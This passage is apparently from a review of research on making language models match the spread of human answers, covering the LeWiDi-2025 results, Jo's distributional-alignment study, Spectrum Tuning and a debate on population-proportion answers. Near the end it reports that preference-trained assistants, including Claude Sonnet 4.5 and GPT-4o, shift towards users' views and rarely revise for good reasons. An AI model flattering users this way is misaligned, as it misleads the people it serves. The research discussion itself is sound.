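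In the soft-label task, systems predicted the share of annotators who chose each label. The organizers scored the rating scales by Wasserstein distance and the other two datasets by Manhattan distance. For a yes/no label, Manhattan distance is twice the TVD. In the other task, systems predicted each named annotator's answer. The table shows soft-label scores for the top four teams in the overall ranking. Lower scores are better, and the columns use different scales.

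| System | Method | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | Fine-tuned language model, with annotators' past labels in the prompt | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | Prompted GPT-4o, with annotators' past labels in the prompt | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | Fine-tuned BERT-based model | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, with demographics | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
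| Baseline | Most common distribution in the training data | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's label first and then calculated the shares from those predictions. Opt-ICL, which won both tasks overall, used a language model that was trained first on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each competition dataset. Its prompt included as many of an annotator's past labels as would fit. Removing those labels hurt performance most, while removing demographics made almost no difference. The broad first stage of training helped only on irony.

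DeMeVa came second with entries that required no model training. The team gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels and asked it for the next one (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The model picked up individual habits. For example, one annotator of the paraphrase data gave a 0 to many pairs that other annotators rated below zero, and GPT-4o did the same when it imitated that person.

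It was worse at predicting when people would disagree about a text. Ignatev and colleagues found that the models often predicted full agreement on items that looked simple. In one exchange, a post recalls the days when the rupee was made of silver, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators thought the reply was ironic.

The competition doesn't give a simple ranking of prompting and fine-tuning. The winner used both, and the BERT-based system, which is much smaller than GPT-4o, did best on the two small datasets, although their test sets have only 50 items each and the organizers counted the three best paraphrase scores as a tie. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, small trained encoders had beaten prompted models on most datasets, but those prompts contained at most five example items and nothing about individual annotators. Prompting seems to become competitive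 once the prompt includes labels from the people whose answers the model has to predict.

Some of the improvements were small. On irony, the winning system got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

All annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore tested whether a system can predict how annotators it has already seen will label new texts, and for two datasets that means four people. *Beyond Demographics* showed that a system can do this well without learning anything that applies to other people.

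### Transfer from one topic to another

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examines what else changes when a model learns to match the share of people who give each answer. The experiments used a very small model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance on held-out OpinionQA questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Using a single higher temperature for all questions, without training, reduced it to 0.17. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from making the answers less concentrated, which requires no knowledge of people's opinions. Jo also split the questions at random, so many test questions came from the same polls as the training questions.

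Open questions were much harder. Jo trained the same model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that surveys 100 people in advance. For one question, people were asked to name something people read besides books, and 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers and 4 road signs. On new questions, training reduced the average TVD from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any human answer fell from about 30% to 20%.

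In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on the others. Its results improved for nearly every pair of topics. They improved most when the model was trained on Covid-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on technology companies and tested on the role of technology in daily life. Jo attributes these improvements to links between the topics, which is plausible. But two of the three pairs were tested on trust, so those questions may have had the most room for improvement. Training on any topic could also teach the model to spread its answers more evenly.

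The training had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo shows. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but cut off about one in three short stories, and its jokes often stopped before the punchline. It had probably learned to stop early from the game show's short answers.

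### Spectrum Tuning

A model trained to match many kinds of distribution might learn a more general skill than one trained on a single survey. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, individual people's ratings, poems and random draws from known distributions.

Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The loss covers only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by giving each possible output the right probability. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer what the source is like. The model sees the data only once, because on repeated passes it could memorize particular answers and become too certain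 of them.

The researchers applied this to base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and compared the fine-tuned models with the original base models and the companies' own assistants. They tested the models on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergence for three of these datasets, along with the average.

| | Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Assistant |
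|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.077 | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Likelihood of reading a book, Gemma 3 12B | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.328 |
| Draws from an urn, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Average, all models and datasets | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |

The assistants were further from the target than their base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The paper reports this for all 21, but Llama's assistant was closer than its base model on the urn task. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one.

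Spectrum Tuning's average advantage over the base models is small, and the main comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives every answer equal probability, so it's hard to tell how well any of these models represents human opinion. The scores also make the base models look better than they are, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

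The training data matters as well as the format. When Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 3,900 examples of ordinary tasks with right answers, using the same format, the average divergence rose to 0.111, worse than the base models. Training on 3,900 examples from their own collection gave 0.086, and training on all 38,800 gave 0.069.

They also repeated the training starting from the assistants. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value the base models had reached. Like the SubPOP result, this suggests that assistant training mostly suppresses the spread. The evidence is somewhat stronger here because the test data came from other sources and covered subjects as different as film reviews and random draws, which leaves less room for relearning. However, the recovery was incomplete on multiple-choice tasks, where the loss was 8% higher than for the models that had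 started from base weights.

### Adapting to one person

Spectrum Tuning also tests whether a model can predict a particular person's next answer to the World Values Survey from some of their other answers. Gemma's assistant model picked the right option 40.4% of the time, close to the base model (42.1%) and the Spectrum-tuned model (42.6%). The models differed more in the probability they gave the person's real answer. Calculated from the loss, this averaged about 2% for the assistant, 22% for the base model and 26% for the Spectrum-tuned model.

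Across the whole collection, Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On general tests of ability, where the examples in the prompt only show what the task is, it increased accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. So instruction-tuned models can still learn from examples, but they seem to have trouble moving away from their initial predictions when the examples conflict with them.

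A Spectrum-tuned model does about as well as its base model on general tests but worse than the companies' assistants, and it often ignores instructions such as "in five words". The researchers raise the possibility that giving good chat answers and faithfully reproducing the spread of human answers conflict so deeply that users will need a separate model for each.

### Should an assistant answer in population proportions?

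Survey researchers have the clearest use for a model that matches the share of people who give each answer. Suh and colleagues want to help them test questions and decide which groups to sample more heavily before paying for a full survey, not to replace respondents. Jo imagines a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure will do. But the researchers and the voter could just ask the model for percentages. The model's answers have to vary as people's do only when a project needs individual answers.

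If an assistant answers in population proportions, the advice a user gets depends on chance. If 60% of people want more car-free streets, 60 of every 100 users are told that the city should expand them and the other 40 that it shouldn't. None of them learns that other users got a different answer. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to judging a model by its combined answers, because each user sees only one conversation.

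They also describe how a model can match the population perfectly and still fail. Assistants trained on human preferences tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Suppose 60 users say they support car-free streets and 40 say they oppose them, and the assistant agrees with all 100. Its answers split 60/40, so the TVD is zero, but no user has heard an opposing view.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want disagreement to be visible within the conversation. They think the assistant should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts with other values, and change its position only when the user offers a reason rather than merely insisting. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted towards users' views and scored low on revising for good reasons. The samples were small (198 and 100), and, as they acknowledge, someone has to decide which reasons count as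 good. They still consider population-level measures necessary, but not sufficient.

Presenting several views can also obscure how common each one is. Overton pluralism requires an answer to cover the range of views, including those few people hold, so an answer can give a view held by 2% of people as much space as one held by 60%. Stating what share of people hold each view would fix that, and assistants are better at stating these shares than at reproducing them.

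Adapting to the user makes most sense when the question is about the user. For example, someone who wants an email in their own style doesn't need the population's average style. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model acting on someone's behalf needs to estimate its uncertainty about that person's wishes, so that it can request clarification when necessary. But Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate goal, because predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a model represents disagreement among people in general. Personalization on contested questions can also become the automatic agreement that Vishwarupe and colleagues criticize.

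None of these aims suits a question that facts can settle. Suppose 30% of survey respondents believe that antibiotics kill viruses. A model that matches the survey would tell 30 of every 100 users that they do. That would be right when simulating a survey but harmful when answering a patient. Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument covers only disputes that facts can't resolve.

The size of the majority isn't a reliable guide to which questions these are. Wu and Bodhwani note that a concentrated distribution is appropriate when people strongly agree, but people can agree on something false, or divide evenly over something that has a known answer. A system also sometimes has to choose one action even though the dispute is real, as when a moderator must either delete a post or leave it up. Many questions are only partly factual. An assistant should give the answer that the evidence supports on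 whether car-free streets reduce traffic accidents, but people who have all the facts can still disagree about how much inconvenience to drivers a reduction would justify.
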